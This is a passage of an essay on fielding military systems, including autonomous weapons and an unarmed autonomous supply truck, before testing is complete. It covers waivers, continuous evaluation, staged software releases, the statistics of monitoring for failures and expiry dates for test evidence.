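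The Army bought far too many augmented-reality headsets for infantry before it knew enough about them. According to GAO, it received nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, although testers may use some of them. If forty headsets would have revealed the same problems, the rest added only expense. Before any early release, it helps to ask how many units the buyer needs to learn what she wants to know.

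### Who may skip a test or a review

American law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full-rate production but not before first use, so commanders can take a system into combat without it. When they do, Congress requires the Pentagon's test office to send it an "early fielding report" (DOT&E, 2010), but the report does not stop the fielding. The office's list shows seven such reports in fiscal 2023, including ones on an aircraft carrier and a large naval drone.

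A planned report may also never be published. DOT&E intended to publish one on the laser vehicles but dropped it because the Army was no longer pursuing the programme. That saved some work but kept the lessons of the deployment from the public and from anyone who wants to put a laser on a different vehicle.

Programmes can field systems early and still test them well, but they don't always do so. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E judged the testing adequate for 24 of the 34 programmes that carried out operational or live-fire tests. It named the lack of operational testing before early fielding as one reason the others fell short.

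Autonomous weapons need extra approval. Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver on grounds of urgent military need.

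Basumallik and colleagues report that the 2026 defence act requires the department to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A law from the previous year also requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on autonomous weapons that the department has approved or deployed, including those that received waivers.

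This waiver lets a weapon skip the senior review but does not exempt it from testing. However, senior officials would ask to see the test results at that review, so a waiver removes one strong reason to have them ready. The notice also describes only the waiver's expected duration, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that nothing requires another notice if the waiver runs longer. They add that old waivers may not appear in later annual reports, and they recommend regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

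The rules may soon change because both houses of Congress have drafted provisions on autonomous weapons for 2027. The Senate draft, however, does not directly address the existing waiver process.

None of these rules covers an unarmed supply truck, so its buyer should write one that does. A reasonable version would let a senior commander who does not run the programme waive one named test, for one named unit, for 60 days. Extending the waiver would require the commander to sign again and somebody to look at what had happened in the meantime.

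### Continuous evaluation

Under ATEC's continuous evaluation, testers keep a running estimate of how well a system works, before and after the first units receive it. Gaydon and Barrett promise a briefing within seven days of each operational event and a full report within 60 days. Evaluators use suitable data from any source, including vendors, university laboratories and ordinary unit training.

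The seven-day briefing is more useful than the full report for software that changes every four weeks, because a full report on release 12 of the truck's software could appear after release 14 has replaced it. The briefing will contain mistakes, but an official can still act on it.

Using data from every source reduces the number of trials needed, but it can also bias the estimate. A vendor has a reason to share data from its good days, and a unit in training may avoid the muddy valley to keep to its schedule. DOT&E also plans to use data from contractors and from the early operation of new systems, and it wants programmes to build diagnostic tools into their software. Automatic logs from every truck on every mission would remove some of the selection bias, because nobody would choose which days to report.

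The command has also changed its safety releases, the documents that allow soldiers to use a system in a trial. A release now describes the hazards, the likely consequences, the precautions and the remaining risk, and the commander decides, where previously the release gave a plain yes or no. The new format shows doubts that a simple approval would hide, but it also moves the decision to someone who may have only ten minutes to read the document before a training exercise. For the truck, "brakes may need 20 metres on wet gravel, so stay below 30 kilometres an hour in rain" would help such a commander more than a probability.

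ATEC has merged its evaluation centre with its operational test command to speed up reports. This removes duplicate reports but may remove an occasional second opinion.

### Retesting and releasing in stages

Each new software release after fielding requires reconsidering part of the decision. The truck's testers cannot repeat every test every four weeks, so they should repeat the ones whose results the changes could affect. If the pedestrian detector changes, for example, they should run more track tests with dummies. They should also test every release in all the situations where an earlier version failed, first in simulation and then, for the worst ones, on the track, because old faults often return.

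Delaying a release to retest it can put people at risk if the release fixes a dangerous fault. Suppose the army's trucks make a total of 200 missions a week, and a fault in their current software hurts someone on one mission in 500. During a four-week test of the repair, the fault would hurt someone on about 1.6 missions, on average. Sending out an untested repair might be worse. The official can often avoid the choice by banning the trucks from the conditions that trigger the fault until the repair has passed its tests.

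She can then release the new software in stages, starting with four trucks under one operator for a week, or about 20 missions. If the update causes a harmful failure on one mission in ten, there is an 88% chance of at least one failure that week. The four trucks would have about two failures on average, compared with about 20 if she had updated the whole fleet at once.

This works well only against gross faults. An update that fails on one mission in 500, twice the allowed rate, would have a 96% chance of getting through the first week without incident. The first group to get an update should be typical of the fleet. If the best crew always gets new software first, the fact that it confuses tired people may not emerge until the rest of the fleet has it. Each truck should keep the old version on board so that a mechanic can restore it in minutes.

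### What the failure count can show

Officials often say they will monitor a system in service and withdraw it if problems appear, but monitoring can fail to reveal that rare failures are happening too often. Suppose the acceptable limit for a fleet of trucks is one harmful failure per 1,000 missions, and officials agree to investigate if they see three or more in 1,000 missions. A fleet exactly at the limit would trigger an investigation 8% of the time by chance. A fleet with twice that failure rate would trigger one only 32% of the time.

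These percentages come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events occur. If the average number of failures is m, the chance of three or more is

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

with m equal to 1 at the limit and 2 at double the limit. More missions help, if the alarm level rises with them:

| Missions | Failures that trigger an investigation | Chance at the permitted rate | Chance at double the rate |
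|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 or more | 8% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 9 or more | 7% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 15 or more | 8% | 90% |

At 200 missions a week, 10,000 missions take nearly a year. By then, a truck with double the permitted rate of harmful failures would have caused about 20 of them, and the software would have changed a dozen times. Checking more often leads to more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 8% for each block of 1,000 missions, a truck exactly at the permitted rate has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in ten blocks. People who have sat through several pointless investigations start to ignore new alarms.

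A large deterioration is much easier to notice. If the failure rate rose to ten times the limit, three or more failures in 1,000 missions would be almost certain. Monitoring therefore protects people fairly well against large increases in the failure rate, but poorly against a rate that is only twice the limit.

Counting near misses, which the runtime monitor can log, gives an earlier warning. Suppose the truck brakes hard for a person on one mission in 50. In 1,000 missions that is 20 events on average, and an alarm set at 27 would sound by chance about 8% of the time. If the rate doubled, it would sound about 99% of the time. But near misses and injuries may not rise together. A more cautious release could brake hard twice as often and hurt fewer people, so someone has to look at the recordings before drawing a conclusion.

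The count is accurate only if soldiers report the failures. If they report half of the harmful ones, a truck that fails at twice the permitted rate will appear to be at the limit. A corporal who expects blame for a scraped gatepost will keep quiet about it, so reports should go to someone other than his commander and be checked against the truck's log of impacts and sudden stops. A useful report includes the software version, the weather, the operator's workload and what happened just before the event, because a total alone won't show that four of the five failures involved low sun.

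### Expiry dates and owners

Since monitoring may miss a slow deterioration, the approval should not last indefinitely. Each piece of evidence can have an expiry date, plus a list of events that end it sooner. For the truck, the list might look like this:

| Evidence | Expires after | Ends sooner if | Renewed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 12 months | Mechanics fit different tyres or brakes, or loads get heavier | A day of braking trials on several surfaces |
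| Stopping for people | 6 months | Engineers change the cameras or the detection software | Staged encounters on a track |
| Handover to the operator | 6 months | The screen changes, or half of the operators leave | Staged requests with current operators |
| Mix of roads and weather | 3 months | The unit moves or the season changes | A comparison of recent missions with the test routes |

The periods are judgements, and a programme should adjust them as it learns. If three annual braking trials show no change, the next can wait two years. If a handover result has changed noticeably after three months, the six-month period was too long.

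What happens on the expiry date matters more than the date. If the truck keeps its full envelope until an official acts, a busy official will let the date pass. If it automatically drops to the narrower envelope, a unit that wants its trucks back on the longer routes has a reason to ask for the test. There should be an emergency exception, with a name and an end date attached, because a unit under fire can't stop to stage 60 handovers.

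Some questions will still be open when the trucks are released, such as how they behave in deep mud. Each needs one named owner with the authority to restrict the trucks, a budget for the missing test and a deadline for reporting. A committee is a poor owner because each member can assume that another is dealing with the problem. A programme manager whose promotion depends on the number of trucks in service is also a poor choice.

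A risk like the SGT STOUT's launcher needs an owner. The Army planned to start replacing the launcher only years after it chose a remedy. It may have had good reasons to wait, such as a shortage of launchers, but an owner would at least have had to state them, say what crews should do with the old launcher in the meantime, and hand the task to a named successor on leaving the post.
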